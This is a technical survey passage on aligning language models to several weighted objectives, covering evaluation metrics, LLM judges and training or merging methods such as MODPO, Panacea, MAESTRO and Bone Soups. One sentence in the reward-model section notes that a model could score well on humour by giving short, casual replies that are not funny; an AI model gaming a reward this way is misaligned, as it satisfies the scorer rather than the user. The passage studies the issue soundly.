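A model that lets users set the weights has to perform well at many settings. Lee and colleagues test two-objective models at eleven settings, from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other in steps of 0.1. They compute four measures from the average rewards at each setting.

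The first is hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of outcomes covers, measured from a reference point. With two objectives, each outcome covers the rectangle between the reference point and itself, and overlapping area counts once. With the reference point at (0, 0), A and C each cover 27 and share 9, so together they cover 45. B adds 6.25, for a total of 51.25.

The result depends heavily on the reference point. Lee and colleagues take the lowest score on each objective across all the methods and settings in the comparison, then subtract a tenth of that objective's range. For A, B and C, this gives (2.4, 2.4). Suppose one model can write only A and C and another can write only B. The first has the larger hypervolume when measured from (0, 0), 45 to 30.25, but the second does when measured from (2.4, 2.4), 9.61 to 7.56. Adding a third model that scores 0 on both objectives moves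 the reference point to (−0.9, −0.9), which puts the first model ahead again, by about 62 to 41. So hypervolumes from different papers are rarely comparable, and adding a weak baseline can change which method comes first.

The other three measures use a total for each setting, which is the weighted sum of the model's average scores at that setting. The inner product is the average of these totals. The minimum scalarised return is the lowest total, and the preference gap is the highest total minus the lowest. The next table shows these measures for five imaginary models at three settings: all the weight on expertise, equal weights, and all the weight on accessibility. Higher is better in every column except the last.

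| What the model writes at the three settings | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Inner product | Minimum scalarised return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 51.25 | 7.83 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| C, B, A | 51.25 | 3.83 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Always A | 27 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Always B | 30.25 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Always a coin flip between A and C | 36 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The second model gives users the opposite of what they request, yet it has the same hypervolume as the first, because hypervolume doesn't depend on which setting produced which answer. The inner product does depend on this, so it is lower for the second model.

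The last two models ignore the weights and have a preference gap of zero. Lee and colleagues warn about this and advise reading the gap together with the minimum scalarised return and the front itself. In this example, the gap and the minimum return are misleading even together, because the coin flip has the best value on both.

Part of the difficulty is terminology. By "worst-served preference", Lee and colleagues mean the weight setting with the lowest total, not the objective with the lowest score. At equal weights the total is 6 for A and 5.5 for B, so replacing B with A would raise the first model's minimum scalarised return. None of the four measures rewards balance within a response.

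Karmakar and colleagues also report Schott's spacing, which measures how much the distance from each outcome to its nearest neighbour varies. A, B and C are evenly spaced, so their spacing is 0, the best possible value. But three nearly identical answers with scores of (5.4, 5.6), (5.5, 5.5) and (5.6, 5.4) also get 0. The researchers' own system had the best spacing of the six methods they tested, but they note that this is partly because its outcomes covered a narrow range.

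Measuring steerability requires both the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its score, and the range of the score. The correlation is 1 if the score rises every time the weight does. Expertise scores of 3, 5.5 and 9 at rising weights have a correlation of 1 and a range of 6. Scores of 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 also have a correlation of 1, but a range of only 0.2, a change few users would notice.

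Small ranges can also be noise. In Karmakar and colleagues' test, the unsteered model received no information about the weights, but its harmonic mean varied by 0.030 across the seven settings, compared with 0.028 for their own system. A correlation across only seven settings is also weak evidence, because it has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### The usual test material

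Most experiments use a few public datasets. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains conversations in which people compared two responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. Lee and colleagues used about 161,000 of its examples for training and 8,500 for testing. They also used BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers about safety, with 30,000 training and 3,000 test examples. UltraFeedback covers more general instructions. Son and colleagues scored responses to 1,000 of its prompts on five objectives, including safety and instruction-following.

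These datasets suit a handful of broad objectives. The Multifaceted set, the source of Luo and colleagues' 945 queries, has 107 narrower preferences in four categories: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. Each preference appears in about 35 queries on average. In the examples Luo and colleagues print, each query has one preference from each category. If that holds throughout, no query requires a text that suits both an expert and a novice, because both belong to background knowledge. The closest case would be an expert reader who wants simple language.

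The objectives in a test also have to conflict. Lee and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with separate rewards for summary quality and faithfulness to the post. The two reward models scored responses almost independently, so there was little trade-off between them. A high score on such a pair is poor evidence that a method can handle conflicting preferences, such as those of the physicist and the beginner.

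### Reward models and judges as scorers

Reward models take few resources to run and give continuous scores, but the definition of an objective varies between them. For humour, for example, Lee and colleagues told their model to be brief and casual, while Luo and colleagues asked for cheerful and amusing responses. Both teams scored the results with the same small classifier, which Lee and colleagues describe as favouring short, casual replies over long explanations. A model could therefore score well for humour by giving short, casual replies that aren't funny. If a method is trained with the same reward model that later scores it, the results also need checking with reward models that weren't used in training.

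Language-model judges can score any preference that someone can describe, which makes them the practical choice for 107 preferences. They agree with each other more often on single attributes than on overall quality. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes. Two judges agreed on which response was better overall in 74.0% of cases, and on individual attributes in 88.2%. Seven people who judged 23 selected cases also agreed more often on attributes (92.3%) than overall (62.1%).

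Agreement was below those high averages on some criteria. When two judges preferred different responses overall, they agreed on which was less harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2%, where guessing would give about 50%. This matters for the teacher, because a specialist will not accept an explanation that gets the physics wrong. Cao and colleagues also measured agreement only among judges and among people, so their figures don't show whether the judges agree with the people.

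*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared a judge with six people on whether responses broke a particular rule. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. This is probably close to the best case for agreement, because each question was yes-or-no and covered only one rule.

Finer distinctions are harder to judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined what models do when a user disputes a claim, and sorted what happened to the claim into four categories. The judge's agreement with a human expert was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), and agreement between two people was 0.54. The paper takes this similarity as a sign that the categories themselves are difficult. But on the items where both people agreed, the judge chose the same category only 44.9% of the time, so the difficulty of the categories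 doesn't fully explain its errors. With only two categories, whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched them 85.2% of the time.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' scores tracked human scores more closely on qualities where people agreed with each other. Part of the effect came from qualities such as conciseness, where most responses got similar ratings. The judgments date from November 2024, so newer judges may do better. But human disagreement does not always explain why a judge's scores differ from people's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967, so noise in the human ratings can explain little of the difference between their scores and a judge's.

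Judges also differ in strictness. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the same responses from their method on Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o passed 75% of them on every preference and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 51%. The two judges ranked most methods similarly, but some gaps between methods appeared with only one judge. On Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o passed 73% of the responses from Luo and colleagues' method and 66% of those from a plain prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 42% of each.

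These results favour asking a judge about one objective at a time, as Son and colleagues did with separate calls to GPT-4o, and combining the scores afterwards. Cao and colleagues tested a version of this by keeping each judge's attribute judgements fixed and learning new weights for them from labelled examples. All 21 judges improved, and average agreement with the reference labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. A developer who already has the user's weights can apply them directly instead of letting the judge decide how much an attribute such as expertise should count.

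### A minimal test protocol

A small test for the teacher's problem could follow these steps:

1. Fix the weights in advance, for example 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% on expertise, with the rest on accessibility.
2. Give every method the same prompts at every setting. With 200 "why" questions and five settings, each method writes 1,000 responses.
3. Include a plain-prompt baseline: the same starting model, with the two objectives and their weights written into the prompt. Run the model without the weights as well, sampling new responses for each setting, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
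4. Score expertise and accessibility in separate calls to one judge, and have specialists and beginners score a sample of the same responses. Count refusals separately.
5. At equal weights, report the average score and the average of each response's lowest score. Across all five settings, report the range of each objective's score and its rank correlation with the weight.

Balance should be measured at equal weights, because a physicist who puts all the weight on expertise has no reason to object to a low accessibility score. Two hundred prompts are enough to detect only large differences between methods. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points with 200 prompts and about 1.6 with 1,000, so a gap of one or two points may be due to chance. Comparing the methods prompt by prompt usually reduces this error.

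Developers also need to decide beforehand how much average quality they would give up for better balance. The decision is easier to trust if they make it before they know which method it favours.

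## Training for chosen weights: one model each, or one model for all

The most direct method, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), fixes the weights and runs ordinary RLHF with the weighted sum as the reward. Each run produces one model for one set of weights, so a teacher who wants equal weights and a physicist who wants 80% of the weight on expertise need separate models.

When each weight setting needs its own model, the number of models grows quickly with the number of objectives. Varying the weights of two objectives in steps of 0.1 gives 11 settings. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested up to ten objectives. Steps of 0.2 gave 21 settings for three objectives and 126 for five, and coarser steps of 0.25 gave 715 for ten. In a safety experiment by Zhou and colleagues, one MORLHF run took 13.8 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). At that rate, 11 settings would take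 about 152 GPU hours and 715 about 9,900.

Many of these runs may be redundant. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model writes answers A, B and C from the earlier example 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. The closed-form solution almost always writes C when the weight on expertise is 0.4 or lower, and almost always A when it is 0.6 or higher. At 0.5 it writes each about half the time, so eleven runs would produce only three distinct models. The change would be more gradual for real requests, which have far more than three possible answers. Even so, Lee and colleagues note that evenly spaced weights generally give very unevenly spaced outcomes.

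### MODPO: a DPO loss with a margin

Zhou and colleagues designed multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) to reach the same optimum without reinforcement learning. It still trains one model per set of weights, but each run works much like DPO. In their safety experiment, a run took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning.

MODPO needs pairs of responses that annotators have compared on one objective, here called k, and a reward model for each of the other objectives. For a pair in which annotators preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

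loss = −log σ( (β / w_k) × [log(policy(y⁺) / ref(y⁺)) − log(policy(y⁻) / ref(y⁻))] − (1 / w_k) × [rest(y⁺) − rest(y⁻)] )

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and rest(y) is the weighted sum of the scores on all objectives except k.

The first square bracket, which also appears in DPO, measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The second part, (1 / w_k) × [rest(y⁺) − rest(y⁻)], is the margin. If the preferred response is also better on the other objectives, the margin is positive, and the model has to raise that response's probability further to reach the same loss. If it is worse on them, a smaller rise is enough, and sometimes the probability should fall. Dividing by w_k puts everything in the units of objective k. When all the weight is on k, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.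 The formula is undefined when w_k is zero.

The loss follows from DPO's expression for the reward in terms of the best policy. Here that reward is the total score, w_k × r_k(y) + rest(y), where r_k(y) is the score on objective k. Solving for that score gives

r_k(y) = [β × log(best(y) / ref(y)) + β × log Z − rest(y)] / w_k

Z cancels in the difference between the two responses' scores, as in DPO, and what remains is the expression inside σ.

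Suppose annotators compare A and C on accessibility, where C is 6 points better, and a reward model for expertise scores C 6 points lower. With equal weights, the margin is (0.5 / 0.5) × (−6) = −6. The average loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals the true accessibility gap of 6. Subtracting the margin contributes exactly 6, so the model leaves the probability of C relative to A unchanged, as it should when both answers have a weighted total of 6. With 80% of the weight on expertise, the margin is (0.8 / 0.2) × (−6) = −24, and β times the first bracket has to be −3.6, which is the difference between C's weighted total of 4.2 and A's of 7.8. Training therefore lowers the probability of C relative to A, even though C wins most of the accessibility comparisons.

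A simpler approach mixes the two sets of comparisons and multiplies each DPO loss by the user's weight. This loses the size of the score gaps. In the same example, A wins nearly all the comparisons on expertise, which carry 80% of the loss, and C wins nearly all those on accessibility. The fitted gap in total score is then about 1.4 points instead of 3.6, and it would hardly change if A's lead on expertise doubled. Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO consistently outperformed this mixture, but they relied on automatic evaluators and used two objectives in all but one experiment.

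### One model that reads the weights

A single model conditioned on the preference weights replaces the collection of separate models. It is trained with many settings of these weights, so users can later change them without changing the model. The main design choice is how to give the weights to the model.

Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts a target score for each objective in the prompt. As Lee and colleagues describe it, developers score existing responses, write the scores into the prompts, and fine-tune the model to reproduce each response given those scores. To use the model, developers need a function that turns preference weights into target scores, and they must know the range of each reward to define it.

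*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) criticizes SteerLM, an earlier method of the same kind, because users can set targets that no response can meet. A user might ask for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest helpfulness and the lowest verbosity. If no such summary exists, training doesn't determine what the model will write. The teacher would have the same problem after asking for 9 on both expertise and accessibility if no text could score 9 on both.

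Wang and colleagues instead propose Directional Preference Alignment, which gives the model a direction in the space of scores. A direction is a list of numbers whose squares sum to one, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. A response's total is then 0.8 × helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity. Among the responses a model can write, one always has the highest total, so every direction sets an achievable goal. Dividing every total by 1.4 doesn't change which response has the highest one. This direction is therefore equivalent to weights of about 57% on helpfulness and 43% on brevity, if brevity is verbosity with its sign reversed.

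For each training prompt, the developers draw five directions. For each direction, the model writes 16 responses, and the developers keep the one with the highest total. They then fine-tune the model on the selected responses, with the direction written in the prompt, and repeat the process with the improved model. Wang and colleagues ran four rounds. The model can learn only from the kinds of responses it already writes at least occasionally. If none of the 16 responses is both expert and readable, there is no such response to select.

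Panacea, by Zhong and colleagues, puts the weights inside the model. It freezes the model's large parameter matrices and adds a small trainable correction to each, called an adapter. The correction is a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a singular value that sets its strength:

correction = σ₁P₁ + … + σ₈P₈ + s × (w₁Q₁ + … + w_KQ_K)

Training sets the strengths σ₁ to σ₈ of the first eight patterns, and these strengths are the same for every user. Each objective also has its own pattern, whose strength is set by the user's weight for that objective. Moving from equal weights to 80% expertise makes the expertise pattern 60% stronger in every adapted matrix and the accessibility pattern 60% weaker. Without the factor s, weights close to 1 would overwhelm the learned strengths, which mostly lie between 0.00001 and 0.01. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the learned s with fixed values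 from 1 down to 0.00001, every one gave a worse front.

For each batch of training data, Panacea draws random weights, inserts them into the adapters and trains on the combined objective. Zhong and colleagues prove that this recovers the whole Pareto front if the conditioned model can reach the best possible value at every setting of the weights and its policies can represent every distribution over responses. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy. But the proof assumes that one small adapter can match many separately trained models, and whether it can is the main thing a user of the method would want to know.

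Panacea also works with the weighted Tchebycheff rule in place of the weighted sum. This is a weighted form of the rule that minimises the largest loss, but it measures each loss from an ideal score instead of the best candidate's score. With an ideal of 9 on both objectives, it picks B while the weight on expertise is between about 0.37 and 0.63, so the teacher can state weights and still get the balanced answer. However, Panacea applies the rule to average scores, so the coin flip between A and C beats B here too.

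The simplest option is to write the weights in the prompt as text. MO-ODPO (2025), a multi-objective form of online DPO, draws random weights, has the model generate two responses, and labels the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards as preferred. It then applies the DPO loss. MOC (2026) also puts the weights in the prompt.

With MO-ODPO, the weights affect training only when they change which response wins. If the two responses are A and B, A wins when expertise has more than about 42% of the weight and B wins below that, so the pair teaches the model to respond to the weights. If they are B and a response that scores 5 on both objectives, B wins at every setting, so the pair can improve the model but can't teach it to respond to the weights. Lee and colleagues re-implemented MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B, and its outcomes stayed close together across the weights after four passes through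 the data. The original paper reported a spread, but its experiments used a larger model, trained it longer and updated all its parameters. Lee and colleagues conclude that the result depends mainly on how varied the starting model's responses already are.

### Choosing which weights to practise on

A conditioned model must be trained on sample preference weights. Panacea and MO-ODPO draw these from a distribution that the developers fix in advance. The model may then perform poorly on weights that are rare in training. Suppose 10% of the sampled weights are hard to serve. A change that gains one point on the other 90% and loses one point on the hard ones raises the average by 0.8 points, so training reinforces it.

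Lee and colleagues designed MAESTRO to adjust the distribution during training. Each request starts with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A system message then describes each objective and instructs the model to prioritise the larger weights. Without these descriptions, the model covered less of the range at the extremes, particularly for humour and helpfulness.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random non-negative numbers that sum to one. It has one parameter α per objective. The table shows how often it gives central and extreme weights with two objectives.

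| α for the two objectives | Both weights between 40% and 60% | One weight above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 13% | 41% |
| (1, 1) | 20% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | 47% | 0.2% |

MAESTRO starts at (1, 1), where every setting is equally likely. An adversary, which is a small calculation separate from the language model, then changes α after each batch:

1. The model answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution.
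2. For each objective, the adversary replaces the eight rewards with smoothed ranks between 0 and 1, so that an objective with a wide spread doesn't dominate. It combines each response's ranks using the weights in that response's prompt. The result is the response's feedback, R.
3. For each objective i, it averages (R − mean R) × (log w_i − expected log w_i) over the batch. This average, g_i, is negative when responses with an unusually large weight on objective i tend to get low feedback.
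4. It multiplies α_i by exp(−0.1 × g_i), so a negative g_i raises α_i.

When both values of α are 1, the expected value of log w_i is −1. With equal weights, log w_i is −0.69 for both objectives, above the expected value. If responses at equal weights get low feedback, both values of α rise and the sampling moves towards the centre. With weights of 95% and 5%, log w_i is −0.05 for the first objective and −3.0 for the second. Low feedback there raises the first α and lowers the second, so later samples favour the first objective more. If responses at both extremes get low feedback, the reductions outweigh the increases, both values of α fall, and the sampling spreads towards the edges.

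The language model then answers 64 prompts with weights from the updated distribution. Each objective has its own value function, and the advantage is what the response achieves minus what the value function predicted. MAESTRO weights the advantages as the prompt specifies, adds them up, and applies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, but limits how far each batch can move the policy. The usual KL penalty also applies. This stage uses the raw rewards, not the ranks, so an objective with a wide spread can still have more influence than its weight suggests. Lee and colleagues expect the separate value functions to reduce this problem only partly.

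One of their examples asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. The trained model lists animals when all the weight is on helpfulness and refuses when all the weight is on harmlessness. At equal weights, it lists animals and advises checking local laws and licences. Unlike the coin flip between A and C, this is a compromise within one response. A weighted sum can favour such a response when the added caution reduces helpfulness only slightly, so B's problem is not inevitable.

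Low feedback at a given weighting doesn't prove that the model needs more training there. In the table for A, B and C, the best possible total is 9 with all the weight on one objective, but only 6 at equal weights. Even a perfectly trained model would score lowest in the middle, so the adversary would keep choosing those weights for training. Lee and colleagues found much higher totals at the extremes than near the centre, which they take as a sign that the adversary concentrates on genuine conflicts. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible total would separate hard settings from undertrained ones, but finding that total for each setting would require the separate MORLHF runs that a conditioned model is meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues also describe the rank-based update as a heuristic, so the support for it is experimental.

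The most direct experiment used HH-RLHF prompts and replaced the adversary with each of the three fixed distributions in the table. For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the best of the three. MAESTRO covered the same range with a better trade-off at every point. For humour and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst, its outcomes bunched together, and MAESTRO's lead over all three was larger. A developer who tuned the distribution on the first pair would therefore have picked the wrong one for the second.

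This may be because the starting model already writes both refusals and full answers, so it needs little training at the extremes of harmlessness and helpfulness. Before training, the reward models for that pair ranked two responses in the same order only 26% of the time, compared with 38% for humour and helpfulness. Humorous and helpful responses are less naturally separated, so the model probably needs more training at the extremes, which (5, 5) rarely provides. Lee and colleagues attribute the difficulty of some settings to the overlap between the two objectives.

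These results come from LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, with responses limited to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Three fixed distributions are a small sample, and a value of α between 1 and 5 might have worked on both pairs. MAESTRO also still involves some tuning. Lee and colleagues tripled the adversary's step size when they moved from two objectives to three.

### One compromise without user weights

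Some methods train a single compromise policy by balancing the objectives' gradients, so nobody has to choose weights. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that objective's score fastest. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm finds the shortest vector that combines the gradients using non-negative weights that sum to one. A small enough step along this vector improves every objective, unless its length is zero, in which case no direction improves them all at a rate above zero.

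Comparing full gradients takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) replaces the comparison with arithmetic on the advantages. Its method, PAMA, sets every negative advantage to zero and then looks for the mix of advantages closest to zero. Since none is negative, that mix is equal to the smallest advantage.

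The derivation leaves out the average over many tokens. For a single token, a choice that is 2 points better than predicted on expertise and 0.5 points better on accessibility gets a signal of 0.5. A choice that is 2 points better on expertise but 1 point worse on accessibility gets no signal. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, He and Maghsudi estimate that choosing the mix takes about 10 operations instead of 10¹². This reduction applies only to that step, since training still requires generating responses and updating the model's parameters.

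He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, assuming smooth losses, a small enough learning rate and bounded rewards. A point is Pareto stationary if some weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, again with non-negative weights that sum to one, equals zero. In the abstract, they describe it as a point where no objective can improve without another getting worse. That is the definition of Pareto optimality, however, and in the body of the paper they call stationarity only a necessary condition for optimality.

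Suppose both scores have a local peak of 4 at one setting of the parameters and a peak of 8 at another. Both gradients are zero at the lower peak, so it is Pareto stationary, even though another policy scores twice as high on both objectives. A policy is also Pareto stationary if only one objective is at a local peak. For example, if small changes can't raise expertise any further, its gradient is zero, and putting all the weight on that gradient gives zero whatever the accessibility score is. The theorem also concerns losses that ignore negative advantages, so it does not directly describe the average scores that a user would care about.

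A policy can also be stationary without balancing the objectives. For example, suppose a policy almost always writes A. B and C are better than A on accessibility but worse on expertise, so neither gets a positive signal under the single-choice reading of PAMA, and the policy stays at A. A policy that starts at B stays at B for the same reason. The compromise therefore depends on the starting model, and a teacher who wants B has no weight to adjust.

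In He and Maghsudi's tests on GPT-2 (125 million parameters), PAMA reached higher rewards for both sentiment and length than MORLHF with fixed weights, over eight runs. These two goals probably conflict only mildly, since a text can be cheerful at almost any length. He and Maghsudi also ran experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO, 2025) is another method in this family.

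### When training is worth it, and how it fails

Training makes most sense when the objectives will stay the same and the model will serve many requests. A school that wants one fixed balance of expertise and accessibility in all its materials needs only one MORLHF or MODPO run. A service whose users choose their own weights has more reason to train a conditioned model, which also took the fewest resources to train in Lee and colleagues' comparison. The museum needs only one text, so generating and scoring many candidates would take fewer resources than training a model. Training also requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

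A conditioned model can partly or wholly ignore the weights. Lee and colleagues suggest that a long prompt makes this more likely, because the extra text reduces the influence of the line with the weights. The KL penalty can also contribute. If a model ignored the weights altogether, each of two objectives would count for half on average, so its reward would be half as strong relative to the penalty as in a specialist model. Dividing the penalty coefficient β by the number of objectives corrects for this. Lee and colleagues got better fronts when they did so, which suggests that their model was not fully following the weights. But the smaller penalty also allowed more drift from the reference model, which may explain part of the gain.

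A model may give similar responses at every setting even when its training has worked. When Lee and colleagues paired faithfulness with a different reward model for summaries, MAESTRO wrote nearly the same summary whatever the weights. Separate MORLHF models also differed only slightly on that pair, because the objectives conflicted little. A few MORLHF runs at different weights can show how much variation to expect.

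Hard trade-offs can also stay under-trained even when the sampling adapts. With two objectives, a Dirichlet distribution can concentrate around one setting or at the edges, but it can't have separate peaks at, say, 30% and 70%. If a model handles both of those settings badly and everything in between well, the adversary can't choose a distribution that focuses on just those two. Lee and colleagues tested at most three objectives. With the 107 preferences in the Multifaceted set, even weights in steps of 0.25 would give about 5.8 million settings, so any sampling scheme would leave nearly all of them unvisited.

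Adding an objective usually requires new training. If the teacher adds humour, MORLHF needs a new run for every set of weights, MODPO needs the same plus a reward model for the margin, and Panacea needs a new pattern in each adapter. Putting the weights in the prompt may reduce the amount of retraining. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the text before the request, and tested it on humour and helpfulness. They also tried the reverse. The transferred models covered most of a front, with a range four to five times that of the starting model given the same prompts. However, both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective was new each time. A model trained this way might respond less well to two unfamiliar objectives, such as expertise and accessibility.

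## Combining separately trained specialist models

Training one specialist model per objective avoids much of this retraining. If the teacher adds humour, developers train a humour specialist and keep the ones they already have for expertise and accessibility. They combine the specialists once they know the user's preference weights. Covering eleven weight settings for two objectives takes two training runs instead of eleven, and covering the 715 settings for ten objectives takes ten.

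Developers can combine specialists by averaging their parameters, which produces a single new model. They can also run all the specialists side by side and mix their probabilities for each next token.

### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed the simplest version. Developers make copies of one fine-tuned model, train each copy on a different objective with reinforcement learning, and average the results:

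merged parameters = w₁ × θ₁ + … + w_K × θ_K

θ_k is the list of parameters in specialist k, and the formula applies to each position in the list. If a parameter is 0.2 in the expertise specialist and 0.6 in the accessibility specialist, equal weights give 0.4, and an 80% weight on expertise gives 0.28. The result is an ordinary model the same size as each specialist. Developers can use the user's weights as the merging coefficients, or try several sets of coefficients on test prompts and keep the best.

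*Personalized Soups* applied the same formula to three pairs of opposite preferences, using six specialists to cover all eight combinations. When the researchers added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, they trained two more specialists to cover 16 combinations. They had to retrain the study's conditioned model on all 16. It is less clear that merging matches a conditioned model's quality. On the original eight combinations, GPT-4 preferred the merged models' responses in 53% of the comparisons that had a winner, but human judges preferred them in 44%.

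### When averaging works and when it breaks

A language model's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging two good models could easily produce a bad one. According to Rame and colleagues, averaging works only if the merged model scores at least the weighted average of the specialists' scores on every objective, a condition they call linear mode connectivity. For example, if one specialist averages 9 for expertise and 3 for accessibility, and the other averages 3 and 9, a model that merges them with equal weights must average at least 6 on both, which is what choosing between the specialists at random would average.

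Rame and colleagues also make the much stronger assumption that the merged models lie on the Pareto front. They present both assumptions as working hypotheses and support them mainly with experiments. They prove approximate versions for a simplified case in which each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters.

The shared starting model matters because two models can behave identically with different parameters, and averaging those parameters can produce a model that no longer works. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give an example from attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each token draws on the others. An attention layer's scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so reversing the sign of every number in both matrices doesn't change the output. But the average of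 the original and reversed matrices is zero, so the averaged layer gives every token the same attention.

Models trained separately from scratch have no reason to store what they learn in matching places, and averaging them generally fails. Copies of one model start with everything in the same place, and fine-tuning usually moves them only a short distance. The formula can also be written as

merged parameters = θ₀ + w₁ × (θ₁ − θ₀) + … + w_K × (θ_K − θ₀)

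where θ₀ is the starting model. Merging adds up the changes that each specialist made, scaled by the weights. While the changes are small, each has roughly the effect it would have alone. As they grow, they start to interact, and the merged model becomes harder to predict.

Coefficients far outside the range from 0 to 1 also enlarge the changes. Shi and colleagues tested whether coefficients of 5 for a helpfulness specialist and −4 for a safety specialist could reverse the safety objective. In their printed example, the averaged model just repeated one word.

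Shi and colleagues prove that, under the KL penalty, sometimes no average of the specialists' parameters gives the best policy for the weighted sum. They add that when such an average exists, its coefficients may differ from the user's weights.

### Why skewed specialists can merge better

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show the problem with a model that has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

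r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4 × (y + 1)²

The best setting for r₁ is (1, 1) and the best for r₂ is (3, −1), so averaging them gives (2, 0). But the best setting when the two rewards are weighted equally is (2, −0.6), because r₂ penalizes errors in y four times as heavily as r₁ does. The merged setting gives rewards of −2 and −5. It is off the Pareto front, because the setting (1.6, −0.26) gives higher rewards on both, about −1.96 and −4.13. The merge is still much better than choosing one of the two specialists at random with equal probability, which would average −4 and −10.

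As the weights change, the best setting moves along a curve from (1, 1) to (3, −1), but merging follows the straight line between those points. The line stays closer to the curve when its endpoints are nearer each other, so Bone Soups trains each specialist on a mixture of the objectives that favors one of them. If one specialist uses 60% r₁ and 40% r₂, and the other uses the reverse, their best settings are about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their average is (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best setting for equal weights.

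The merging coefficients now have to account for the mixtures. A user who asks for 60% r₁ should get the first specialist unchanged, not 60% of it. Let m be the main objective's share in each specialist's training reward. (Xie and colleagues call it β, which here stands for the KL penalty.) The other objectives split the remainder equally, so each gets b = (1 − m) / (K − 1). The coefficients have to satisfy, for each objective k,

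m × c_k + b × (sum of the other coefficients) = w_k

Xie and colleagues solve these equations by inverting a matrix. Since the coefficients sum to one, the solution simplifies to

c_k = (w_k − b) / (m − b)

With m = 0.6 and two objectives, equal weights give coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5. Weights of 80% and 20% give 2 and −1, and putting all the weight on one objective gives 3 and −2. A negative coefficient means that the merged model lies on the line through the two specialists, beyond one of them. These coefficients are less extreme than they look, because specialists trained on similar mixtures should lie close together.

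Extending the line has a drawback, though. The next table shows how far the merged setting falls short of the best possible weighted sum in the two-parameter example. The last column averages this shortfall over eleven settings spaced 0.1 apart.

| Main objective's share (m) | Equal weights | All weight on r₁ | All weight on r₂ | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure specialists) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
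| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | less than 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Skewing the mixtures improves results in the middle of the range and worsens them at the ends. In this example, m = 0.6 works best for a teacher who wants equal weights, and the pure specialist works best for a physicist who puts all the weight on expertise. On average, a setting between these two works best.

Real models differed from the example at the extremes, where only one objective counts. Xie and colleagues trained models to answer questions from supplied texts, including specialists trained on mixtures of rewards that favored one objective. Merges extrapolated from these specialists scored higher on single objectives than specialists trained on those objectives alone. The difference seems to come partly from training. When factuality was the only reward, the model drifted quickly from the reference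 model and reached the limit at which the researchers stop a run. Training on a mixture was steadier and ended with higher factuality, even though factuality counted for less of the reward. Xie and colleagues suggest that several reward models partly correct each other's mistakes.

### How much the skew matters

The best share depended on the pair of objectives, even within the same question-answering test. The table gives hypervolumes, which can be compared only within a row.

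| Objectives | Pure specialists | m = 0.8 | m = 0.7 | m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Every skewed version beat the pure specialists, but each pair had a different best share. To choose a share, Xie and colleagues trained each version for a fifth of the usual steps and kept the one with the largest hypervolume. This method picked 0.6 for all three pairs, but that was the best share for only one. For the other two, the result was at most 0.03 worse than with the best share. Testing three shares this way increases training compute by up to 60%.

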